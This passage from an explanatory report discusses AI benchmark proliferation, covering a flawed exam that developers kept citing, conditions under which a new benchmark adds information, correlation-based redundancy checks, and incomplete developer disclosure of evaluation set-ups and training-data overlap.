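Finding faults in a benchmark doesn't always stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of developers' mentions of the exam in 2025 came after that report.

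Relying on a few tests is also risky, because developers would know exactly what to train for, and a leak from one of five tests would damage a fifth of the evidence. The critics have the stronger case on general ability, where a twentieth similar test adds almost nothing but still needs maintenance, but a much weaker one on subjects such as avoiding detection or following export law, which have few good tests or none.

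### When a new benchmark adds information

A new benchmark helps people compare the leading models if it meets five conditions:

- It isn't saturated, so better models can still pull ahead by more than the measurement error.
- Existing tests don't already predict its results.
- Its scores predict something that matters to the person using them.
- Testers run it on the same models, with the same set-up.
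- Testers and developers report all the results, including the losses.

A benchmark builder can check for redundancy by predicting each model's score on the new test from its scores on the old ones. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) does this for 12 benchmarks of AI for the physical world and finds that some add much more information than others. BBH and MMLU-Pro scores have a correlation of 0.96, so either test leaves only about 8% of the variation in the other unexplained, and some of that is noise. IFEval and MuSR scores have a correlation of 0.32, which leaves about 90% unexplained. A faulty test can also produce unexplained variation, so a low correlation is a reason to add a benchmark only if there is separate evidence that the benchmark is valid.

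A full report would include the number of tests and model versions the developer tried, the scaffold and token budget, and any overlap between the test and the training data. Current practice falls well short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) finds that developers differ considerably in how much they disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Zhang, in *Position*, found that developers had published their training data or figures on its overlap with test questions for only nine of the 30 models examined.
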